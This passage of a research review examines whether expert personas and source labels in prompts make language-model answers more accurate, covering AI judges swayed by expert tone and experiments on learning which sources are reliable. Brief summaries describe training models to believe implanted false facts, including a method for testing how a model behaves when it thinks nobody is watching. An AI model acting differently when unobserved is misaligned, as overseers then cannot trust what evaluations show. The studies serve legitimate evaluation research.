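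The effect on expert depth varied much more between models. Depth rose by almost 20 points in the Qwen models and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had room to improve, since it scored 3.26 out of 5 without a persona, about the same as the largest Qwen model. Llama's gain of one point could easily be chance (p = 0.11), although Ji and colleagues count Llama among seven models that improved.

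Part of the Qwen gain came from longer answers. Among pairs of similar length, the gain in depth was 0.46 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.97 over all pairs. The rest may be a real improvement. In one case, a user asked for a method of detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The answer to the plain request described a standard prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, the answer also addressed the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that giving a lot of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury.

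### Unsupported detail

Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that personas increase "unsupported real-world specificity", such as statistics, citations and names that nothing in the conversation supports. But the changes in the table are small, from -2.45 to +0.91 points, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly but significantly. Without a persona, all the models scored between 4.63 and 4.88 out of 5. When Ji and colleagues adjusted the Qwen results for length, the difference disappeared. They therefore attribute the effect to the extra material that personas add, and don't claim that a persona makes a text of a given length less trustworthy.

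Direct comparisons gave a stronger result. When an AI judge compared the two answers to the same request on this quality alone, it preferred the persona's answer only 22% to 36% of the time in the six models tested. The checklist couldn't separate the answers well because most passed nearly every item, while a direct comparison can pick up even one extra doubtful statistic. The personas probably added unsupported details, but usually only a few.

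The judge looked nothing up, so an answer could lose marks for correctly giving the height of the Eiffel Tower without a source. The false claim that antibiotics cure colds would pass, because it contains no figure, name or citation. Ji and colleagues warn against reading the score as a measure of verified falsehoods. They also sorted by type 321 failures from the largest Qwen model with a persona, about 7% of its answers. A third were statistics and a quarter were named people or institutions. The researchers didn't sort the failures without a persona, so these shares don't show what the persona added.

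In the paper's most extreme case, the model with a persona added citations that nothing in the conversation supported. A user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a persona, the model refused. As a "Medical Researcher", it supplied X-ray measurements and a journal article with volume and page numbers, and later a doctor's signature. The persona raised the score for expert depth from 1.0 to 5.0 but lowered the score for avoiding unsupported detail from 5.0 to 2.6. The refusal scored 5.0 on the second measure because it contained nothing that needed support.

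### Judges that may reward an expert tone

Most of the gains in these studies come from an AI judge's scores, and such judges can give high scores to answers that sound expert but aren't good. Hu and colleagues found this while building PRISM, when they had each model score its own answers one at a time, with and without a persona. Mistral scored the maths persona's answers higher 68% of the time, although the separate judge scored the same persona almost 3 points below the plain model. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was favouring long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were right. They solved the problem by showing the model both answers together, in both orders, and counting a win for the persona only if its answer won both times.

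Other experiments separate the way an answer is written from its content. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language, including appeals to authority, to wrong solutions to maths problems, and all 14 AI judges it tested often gave these solutions inflated scores. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Answers written under expert personas tend to contain more explanation, so they may score higher even when nobody intends to persuade.

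An explicit claim of expertise can have the same effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18% towards the answer labelled as an expert's when the other author was unknown, compared with 7% for the label "human". The experiment tested labels rather than tone, but an answer written under a persona can contain its own label. The "analyst" in the salary example began by announcing its role, so hiding the prompt from a judge doesn't always hide the persona.

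Ji and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the judge by having four models score the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model.

| Change with the persona, on a five-point scale | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Completeness of the finished work | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
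| Correctness in the subject | +0.08 | +0.02 | -0.07 | -0.15 |
| Absence of unsupported detail | -0.02 | -0.05 | -0.16 | -0.20 |

All four judges rated the finished work, such as a plan or a piece of code, as more complete with the persona. The gain in depth was close to zero with Claude as judge. Two judges scored correctness higher with the persona and the other two scored it lower, so the gains of up to 9 points in the earlier table are not evidence that personas made answers more accurate.

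Three human annotators largely agreed with the main judge about depth, but they used the same checklists. Their agreement shows that the judge applied the checklists much as people would, but not that the checklists capture what a specialist would value.

### Expert manner and correct answers

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5, with separate scores for accuracy, depth of expertise and clarity. A simple prompt such as "You are an expert economist" raised depth from 3.64 to 3.82, lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72 and left accuracy at 4.05. More elaborate expert descriptions raised depth further, to 3.92, but lowered clarity to 4.55 and accuracy to about 4.0.

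The elaborate descriptions encouraged professional terminology, so some of the added depth may just be vocabulary. Xiao and colleagues warn that their judge may also have favoured length and professional terms. The personas did best on requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain, and worst on requests for an explanation, where a plain answer is often more useful.

A role can change a model's accuracy without adding knowledge. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on routine ones.

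The emergency roles also made the models more likely to recommend emergency care regardless of the case, by up to 21 points in one model. The gain on emergency cases may therefore come partly from recommending emergency care more often. For example, if 90% of patients in one group and 20% in another needed emergency care (invented figures), a model that sent everyone to hospital would be right 90% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, without any medical judgement. Abdullahi and colleagues describe the persona as a prior, a starting assumption that suits some cases and not others.

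Three clinicians among the paper's authors also compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a medical persona. When they were at least 50% confident, they judged the medical persona's answer safer 77.5% of the time. The researchers had picked the pairs so that AI judges favoured the medical persona in half of them, so the clinicians can't simply have shared the AI judges' preferences. The clinicians had little confidence in 95.9% of their choices about the quality of the reasoning.

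People can tell style from accuracy when the task makes them check. Examiners for the *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) study marked AI answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam and rated their style and language very highly, but the answers cited laws that don't exist or applied real ones to the wrong point. The paper warns that such texts give non-experts a "false sense of legal correctness". The study didn't compare answers with and without an expert persona, but the medical case study described by Ji and colleagues also combined an expert style with references that a reader would have to check.

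### A document that sounds expert

Such answers, like a sales page by a "leading expert", can mislead readers who rely on technical vocabulary, references and a confident structure, because these are easier to produce than correct content.

The two may resemble each other for different reasons. A sales page sounds expert because its owner wants to sell something. The models in these studies were instruction-tuned, and their developers had trained them partly on judgements of which answers were better. Judges who like an expert manner could have taught the models to produce it. None of these studies tested a base model, so the unsupported references aren't evidence that the word "expert" makes unreliable documents more likely.

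References could also be wrong even when a prompt selects exactly the right kind of document. A genuine medical article has citations, measurements and names, so a base model that continues one has to supply them, and it will invent a plausible reference if it hasn't learned a real one.

Expert documents are harder to imitate in this way because they contain more specific statements. Suppose, with invented figures, that each statement a model makes is right 95% of the time. An ordinary answer with five statements would be free of errors 77% of the time, and an expert-style answer with fifteen only 46% of the time, even though the expert answer is just as accurate per statement and contains about three times as many correct facts. To distinguish this effect from a real loss of accuracy, researchers would have to check every statement in both answers against outside sources and report both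 the number of errors and the error rate.

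## Whether models learn which kinds of writer are accurate

An expert manner is easy to copy, so a model can make good use of "written by a leading expert" only if it has learned which features of a text go with accurate statements and which go only with a confident style. For example, it would need to learn that the phrase is better evidence of accuracy in a hospital leaflet than above an advertisement for ear drops. It isn't obvious how training could teach this, because almost nobody labels the sentences in a training corpus as true or false.

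### Learning accuracy without labels

A network trained to predict text will learn which writers are accurate only if that improves its predictions. It does if writers who are right about one thing tend to be right about others. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all writers are careful and right 90% of the time, and the other half are careless and right 50% of the time. A writer's next statement then has a 70% chance of being true. After one true statement the chance rises to 76%, and after one false statement it falls to 57%. A network that can tell true statements from false ones can therefore predict the rest of the text better. If all writers were equally accurate, knowing whether a writer's earlier statements were true would not help it predict whether the next one is.

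Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in a very small network in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Their training data grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Its internal values began to separate true statements from false ones only much later, and this separation then improved its predictions. The researchers also found signs of this pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

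The order suggests that if a network hasn't learned the facts of a subject, it can't use them to identify inaccurate writers and has to rely on other signs, such as style and the writers' claims. Users are most likely to add "written by a leading expert" to difficult questions, where the network may have learned the fewest facts.

### The truthful persona

No source is right about everything, so a language model needs some way to connect writers who are accurate on different subjects. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that accurate sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model uses these features to group them into a "truthful persona". Under this hypothesis, the model infers from the prompt whether the text belongs to that group and continues it accordingly.

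They first tested whether a model's internal state can be used to predict, before it answers, whether the answer will be true. They gave the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and had an automatic judge mark its answers. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's internal values, to predict the mark from the question alone. The probe was right up to about 70% of the time. This is a modest improvement over always predicting a false answer, which would have been right about 61% of the time because Alpaca answered only about 39% of the questions truthfully.

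Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so the probe may instead have detected questions that are likely to lead to a mistake. Joshi and colleagues themselves think it probably picked up the question's style or its false assumptions.

Next, they trained Alpaca further on the true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%, which concerned unrelated facts. They trained other copies on the false answers, and on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column gives results from a separate test of 83 questions about misconceptions.

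| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Learning that blood type has no influence on personality can't teach a model about the climate, so the gain on TruthfulQA suggests that training changed something more general than individual facts. Training on a quarter of the questions produced about the same gain as training on all of them, which suggests that the model already had many of the right answers. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to say "no" without learning anything about truth. On the separate test, the gain from training on true answers was 5 points,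 well within the margin of error of about 10 points, while the loss from training on false answers was 23 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can push a model towards misconceptions in general than that it can push one towards accuracy.

### Invented arithmetic

To find out where a truthful persona might come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each line of the training text contained the name of an imaginary source, called an agent, along with a calculation and the agent's answer. Each operator had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction, so 3 and 2 could give either 5 or 1.

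The training text showed three agents using all four operators and four other agents using only three. The network then had to predict these four agents' answers on the missing operator. In one version of the text, two of the fully observed agents were accurate on every operator and the third was inaccurate on every operator. The network predicted correct answers for a partly observed agent who had been accurate on the operators shown, and incorrect answers for one who had been inaccurate. In the other version, each fully observed agent was accurate on only two operators, with little overlap between agents. The network then predicted wrong answers even for the most accurate partly observed agent, because the fully observed agent that agent most resembled was wrong about the missing operator.

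Accuracy carried over to a new subject only if the agents that were accurate on one subject were also accurate on others. Real writers probably fall between the two versions of the experiment, since a good heart surgeon may have poor opinions about economics. The experiment also made the network's task easier by naming the agent on every line. Agents couldn't make claims about themselves, so the network never had to distinguish an accurate writer from one who only claimed to be accurate.

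### Tags with a good or bad record

A network can also learn to treat sources differently even when their names are meaningless. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by further training Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". In the first stage, the training text included questions and answers about these strings, for example that xyz was a queen. Separate lines stated whom each string stood for. Each of these definitions began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

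In the second stage, the training text contained only definitions of new strings, some with each tag, and nothing showed whether the definitions were correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new strings, and it answered better about those defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It must have come from the first stage, because in the second stage the two kinds of definition differed only in their tags.

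The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike, and it treated them more differently as the tags became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with that tag than on right definitions with the unreliable one, so the tag's record outweighed the evidence from the questions and answers.

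On a test that asked directly whom a string stood for, the model unexpectedly did better with definitions under a third tag, which it had never seen, than with those under the reliable tag. If it had only learned to disregard the unreliable tag, we would expect it to do about equally well with the other two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

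The effect concerns what a model learns from training documents, not how it uses a prompt. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions into the prompt with the question, the model used them as usual and the effect disappeared. The experiment therefore suggests that a network could learn less from documents with an unreliable label, but doesn't show how it would continue a prompt with one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used only artificial data, which they name as a limitation.

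### TechNews and BusinessNews

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented 60 chatbots, each with a task such as answering in German, and wrote two conflicting descriptions of each one. One description began with "TechNews" and the other with "BusinessNews", names that sound like real publications. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which matched one of the two publications. They trained the largest GPT-3, a base model, on this text and asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

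| Share of the unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Share of the model's answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right in 75% of the examples, the model followed it more than 75% of the time. This is sensible, because a reader who knows only that one source is right three times out of four should always believe it over the other. The model learned this from a small set of examples, though the task was easy, with only two sources and every description labelled with its source.

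The model only had to recall which task a chatbot performed. Berglund and colleagues also tried asking models to act as the more reliable source, for example by answering in German, but the early results were inconclusive.

### Documents about false facts

Tests with more realistic documents found much less sensitivity to the source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false statement as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. In one test, they rewrote the documents to include real, well-known people and institutions, invented but believable ones, or none. The model adopted the false statement about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model slightly less likely to adopt it on some tests. How directly the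 documents stated the claim and how well they agreed with one another mattered much more.

Models also gave up trained beliefs more easily when those beliefs contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

The test with rewritten names is evidence against the idea that a model already learns less from sources that seem less credible. It is still compatible with the tag experiments, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave their model evidence that one tag was right and the other wrong. Slocum and colleagues gave no such evidence about the names in their documents, and every document supported the same false statement, so the model had no better source to compare them with.

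Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to act on whatever statement appeared inside a special tag. They used documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside the tag. When they then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them, the model acted on these facts without mentioning the tag 86% of the time, compared with 9% before the training. Developers could use this method to test how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

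They also included some documents about true facts, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign that the text was false. A network learns what any label means from the text that follows it. If false documents always followed the tag "facts" or the phrase "this is a true account", either could come to indicate falsehood.

### Weighing sources in a prompt

Chat assistants that search the web face a related problem, because they receive several documents and have to select which to use. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this in *The SMeL Test* with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that models could not have learned the answers in training. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, and a fan fiction website. Others were rambling conspiracy texts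 with no named source. Each document was labeled with its source, and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

The test has three tasks. In one, the only relevant document is untrustworthy, so the model should answer with some form of "I don't know". In another, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document contain different answers, and the model should give the trustworthy one. In the third, the model summarizes two such documents and should leave out anything found only in the untrustworthy one. The table shows how often models failed when the untrustworthy document was a conspiracy text. For the last two tasks, the figures are averages over the three trustworthy sources.

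| Model | Untrustworthy document only | Two conflicting documents | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 35% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 5% | 9% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 4% | 28% |
| o3 | 100% | 11% | 43% |

The last three models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did much better than the other two when the documents conflicted. Larger models in the same family were not clearly better than smaller ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

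The difference between the first two columns shows that the models could usually identify the better source. When they had only a bad one, most repeated it anyway, perhaps because a question followed by a document that answers it looks like a request to find the answer there. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model could correctly identify the better sources when asked. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the point that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but its answer named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

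Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the conflict task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a website that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 29% of these pairs and Llama on 43%, compared with averages of 20% and 32% on the invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because both were written in the style of news. If so, the models were judging partly by style, which an unreliable writer can easily copy. Gemini failed on 24% of the pairs, but mostly by answering "I don't know" (22%), so it seldom gave the unreliable article's answer.

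Ahdritz and Kleiman aren't surprised by these failures, since developers usually train models on text without any record of where it came from. They suggest adding information such as web addresses to the training documents.

### Discounting a boast and continuing it

The tag and news-source experiments give some reason to expect that a base model could learn on its own that "written by a leading expert" is often an empty claim. If pages with that line often contradict the rest of the corpus, the line resembles the unreliable tag. The model might then learn less from those pages and answer better when a prompt omits such claims.

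But a user who puts a claim of expertise into a prompt is asking the model to continue a page that makes that claim. In the invented corpus of a thousand documents, 63% of all documents were reliable, but as few as 36% of those that claimed an expert author. A network that had learned nothing about the claim would continue such a page with text typical of a reliable document 63% of the time. A network that had learned the frequencies perfectly would do so only 36% of the time. Learning which writers are accurate can therefore make the answer worse, because a good predictor continues a page that claims expertise the way such pages really continue.

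When an agent had usually been wrong, the networks trained on invented arithmetic predicted another wrong answer. Joshi and colleagues could read both the correct and the incorrect answer from a network's internal state, whichever agent the line named. The network apparently worked out both and gave the one the agent was more likely to give. Lin and colleagues call the equivalent errors in language models imitative falsehoods, because the model repeats a mistake that people often make in writing.

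Instruction tuning might change this. Joshi and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more truthful because a model that already has the right answer only has to learn to give it. After such training, a chat model could use what it has learned about boastful pages to answer more carefully. But in the SMeL results, chat models that could identify the worse source often used it anyway.

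In these experiments, the reliable tag and TechNews count as "reliable" because they agreed with the rest of the training text, and the network had no other evidence of their accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a common conspiracy theory could gain credibility in the same way, because its many supporters seem to confirm one another. Copies of a sales page on hundreds of websites would also agree with one another, including on the line that credits a leading expert.

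## Source labels and demonstrated skill in place of the writer's own claim

The owner of a sales page can credit it to a leading expert and copy it to hundreds of websites, but can't easily put it on a hospital's website. Whoever compiles a corpus usually knows each page's web address and can put it before the text as a source label. A prompt that begins with the hospital's address then refers to a group of documents that writers can't join just by claiming expertise. A prompt can also leave out claims of reliability and open with accurate work, such as correct answers to other questions.

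### Labels that writers don't control

A source label avoids part of the problem because it is harder for an unreliable writer to add than a phrase claiming expertise. If 5% of reliable documents and 0.5% of unreliable ones came from hospital websites (invented figures), the label's likelihood ratio would be 10. In the corpus of a thousand documents, where 63% were reliable, about 94% of documents with that label would be reliable, compared with as few as 36% of those claiming an expert author.

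A medical journal's web address could also indicate a text's genre more clearly than a prompt's layout does, so a claim of expertise next to the address would be less likely to make the text look like an advertisement.

The protection is incomplete, because the owner of a website chooses its name, and a name like "tinnitus-facts.org" claims accuracy just as a sentence on the page could. One address can also cover thousands of writers, as Reddit's does, and an advertiser can pay to place a page on a respectable site. Even a correct label records only where a text came from, so the network still has to learn which sources are accurate.

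### Web addresses in front of every document

Hubinger's group and others recommended adding web addresses to training documents. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, every document began with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The training program measured errors only on the document, so the network learned what tends to follow an address without having to predict the address. The last 10% of training used no labels, because a model trained with labels throughout did badly when tested without them, averaging 50.3% on ten tests compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

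The MeCo models are base models, so the results are direct evidence about document selection. The main model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. It averaged 56.7% with no address in the prompt, and an ordinary model matched that score only after training on 50% more text. This gain shows that labels helped the model learn, but not that a label in a prompt makes answers more accurate.

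To test this, Gao and colleagues started each prompt with a web address written to suit the test, such as www.sciencestudyquiz.com for science questions. They didn't pick the best of several addresses, so their results avoid the selection effect that made the best of 162 roles look useful. The addresses raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the ordinary model's from 55.7% to 55.8%.

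The results for individual tests were more mixed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the address raised the MeCo model's score by 1.4 points and the ordinary model's by 1.3. On TruthfulQA, the scores rose by 1.6 and 1.9 points, and on the easier of two sets of science questions, they fell by 1.5 and 1.3. The ordinary model's scores changed by similar amounts, so labelled training can't explain these changes.

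The prompts in that experiment also contained five solved examples, which already showed the model that it was continuing a quiz. Without the examples, the address made more difference. The table shows the MeCo model's accuracy with two real addresses: 4chan, which is known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site. The last column shows its accuracy with five solved examples and no address.

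| Test | Question alone | boards.4chan.org | www.factmonster.com | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easier set | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 75.7% |
| Science questions, harder set | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% | 51.2% |

The trivia site's address raised scores on all four tests and 4chan's lowered them on all four, as we would expect if the address shifted the model towards better or worse documents. The largest gain was 6.2 points, on CommonsenseQA, where 4chan's address lowered the score by 1.1 points. But a trivia site consists of questions followed by answers, and an anonymous forum doesn't, so the trivia address may have helped by making quiz-style text more likely, whether or not the answers were accurate. Testing the address of a joke quiz site, with the same format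 but wrong answers, would help to separate the two explanations.

These are also small effects in a small model. Each test used up to 1,000 questions, so the loss of 1.1 points with 4chan is about eleven answers. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. To estimate how much chance matters, they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary model's training with different text, and the three averages ranged from 55.5% to 55.7%. This estimate leaves out any variation from the first 90% of training. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with labels but tested addresses in prompts only on the 1.6-billion-parameter one.

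### Addresses that don't exist

The address for OpenBookQA, www.factquizmaster.com, was invented. Gao and colleagues present this as an advantage, because users can make up an address for any purpose. But it is a problem for the idea that labels work through a source's record, because a site that doesn't exist has no record. The model can only have responded to what the name suggests, presumably because words such as "fact" and "quiz" occur in the addresses of real quiz sites. An invented address can therefore also be a boast, since "leadingexpert.com" makes the same claim as the byline.

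The evidence that invented web addresses improve accuracy is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction attributes a gain of 6 points on commonsense questions to factquizmaster.com, but the detailed results attribute it to a real site, Fact Monster. The only separate result for the invented address is on OpenBookQA with five solved examples, where accuracy rose from 51.2% to 51.6%. The best evidence that invented addresses help is the gain of half a point across all ten tests.

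Gao and colleagues also ran the experiment with each address in the training text replaced by a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The resulting model scored 56.7% without a label in the prompt, the same as with real addresses, so the benefit to learning came from marking which documents came from the same site. Such strings could also help separate the effect of a site's name from the effect of its record. If researchers put the string for Fact Monster in the prompt, any gain would have to come from the site's own pages, because the string itself suggests nothing. Similarly, Krasheninnikov's group found that their model learned to treat two meaningless tags differently.

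The researchers offer two explanations for the benefit. The network may learn which sources are useful and rely on them more, or it may organise what it learns better without identifying which sources are good. The first explanation would require the network to distinguish between sources in a very mixed collection. Wikipedia was the most common site in the main corpus, but Urban Dictionary and a fan fiction archive were fourth and fifth.

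A label can also help just by supplying missing information. When training text is cut into pieces, a sentence such as "He was born in Hawaii" is no use to a network if nothing shows who "he" is. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) gave a base model further training on Wikipedia, with the article's title in front of every sentence. The share of names in the model's output that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article fell from 52.4% to 34.4%. After further training without the titles, it was 52.5%. Both versions were trained on the same source, so the source's reliability can't explain the difference.

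### Tags from an automatic scorer

Developers can also label training text by quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had a program score every sentence in the training text and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. Users then begin their prompts with the "good" tag. The tag is similar to the special symbol that a commenter on Nardo's essay proposed for true documents. As long as developers keep the tags out of ordinary text, writers can't add them to their own work.

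The method worked well for what the scorer measured. In one experiment, the scorer estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Across 4,096 texts from each model, the average toxicity was 0.0141 for an ordinary model with 124 million parameters and 0.0011 for one trained with tags, a reduction of more than 90%.

None of the scorers measured factual accuracy, although Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things they want models to avoid. In the closest experiment, the scorer checked each line of Python code against a style guide, and the researchers then tested whether the model's programs worked. The model trained with tags solved fewer problems than the ordinary one. The tag for tidy code therefore didn't select code that was more likely to work, and a tag for expert-sounding text might similarly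 not select accurate text.

How much the tag helps depends on the scorer. Suppose one scorer gives the good tag to 90% of reliable documents and 20% of unreliable ones, a ratio of 4.5. In the invented corpus, the tag would raise the probability that a document is reliable from 63% to 88%. If a second scorer tagged the same share of reliable documents but favored credentials and technical vocabulary, and so tagged 60% of unreliable ones as well, the probability would rise only to 72%. Boasting would then work again, because a writer could get the tag by sounding like an expert. But developers can test a scorer on documents that people have checked and replace it if it fails, which they can't do with a phrase that writers already use.

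A good tag makes good text more likely, but the rest of the prompt still matters. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to draw out toxic text, over ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far. The model trained with tags remained much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity score rose round after round with no sign of levelling off.

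### Prompts that name a source

Most users can't change how a model was trained, but they can name a source in the prompt. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added phrases like "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions, then measured how much the model quoted and how often it was right. The quoting score is the share of 25-character sequences in the model's text that appear exactly in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own articles score 99.9%, and random documents from the Pile score about 17%.

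The table shows results for ChatGPT, an instruction-tuned model, on two sets of questions. Quoting is for Natural Questions.

| Line added to the question | Quoting | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| A request to use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
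| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 33.0% | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| A line claiming to have found a direct quote on Wikipedia | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| A request to use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |

The request that produced the most quoting raised accuracy by 1 point on one set and lowered it by 1.2 on the other. "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised it by 1.9 and 1 points. The line that claimed to come from a confident expert editor hardly affected quoting but lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 4.6 points. Claiming expertise did worse than naming a source in this comparison, one of the few to test the two directly. But the line promising a direct quote lowered accuracy even more without mentioning expertise, so the cause may be the first-person wording these two lines share.

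Quoting couldn't have helped ChatGPT find the answers in this table, because the model answered each short question before explaining its answer, and Weller and colleagues measured quoting only in the explanation. In a separate check of answers to Natural Questions, they found false information in 20% of those with the least quoting and 6% of those with the most, though each group had only 50 answers. They also found that models quoted more when a question was about things that often appeared together in the corpus. Earlier research had found that models answer such questions more accurately, so a familiar subject could explain both the quoting and the accuracy.

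Other sources gave similar results. Asking ChatGPT to use the American tax code raised its quoting on tax cases from 4.4% to 13.3% and its accuracy from 52% to 55%. With PubMed, a database of medical research, quoting rose by 5.5 points on one set of questions and accuracy by 1.4 points. A model can also quote accurately while giving the wrong answer. When asked what Smokey Bear says only you can do, a version of GPT-J answered "remember" instead of "prevent forest fires", then supported its answer with an explanation that overlapped more with Wikipedia than before.

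Weller and colleagues also compared a base model with an instruction-tuned version of it, which the persona studies did not do. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 quoted roughly twice as much when asked to use Wikipedia, while T5 without instruction tuning quoted about the same amount either way. The request therefore seems to have worked mainly because the model followed instructions. However, this comparison measured quoting, not accuracy. Few documents contain such a request, so a base model has little reason to respond to it. A prompt laid out like a Wikipedia article would be a fairer test of document selection.

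The request had little effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024). Quoting rose only from 34.9% to 36.2%, and the answers became longer. The researchers then had the model write several answers to each question, paired answers of similar length, and trained it to prefer the one in each pair that quoted Wikipedia more. Quoting rose to 54.5%. Before the training, the model answered that LeBron James had won the most NBA most valuable player awards, although the same answer listed five for Bill Russell and no number for James. Afterwards it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six.

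This training involved no fact-checking, yet the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, a gain of about 40 questions out of 817, which is close to the margin of error. Scores fell slightly on exam questions (46.4% to 45.7%) and school maths (20.9% to 19.8%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in truthfulness to Wikipedia's reliability. Since the source has to be chosen well, the method relies on developers, rather than the model, to decide which source to trust.

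### True and false openings

A prompt can also be accurate without claiming to be. Lee and colleagues gave base models of five sizes an opening sentence that was either true, such as that shortness of breath is a symptom of lung cancer, or false, such as that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer. They again counted the names in each continuation that were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article.

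| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported names after a true sentence | After a false sentence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 67.7% | 4.0 |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 60.8% | 4.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 56.8% | 4.4 |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 47.5% | 6.9 |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 40.5% | 7.2 |

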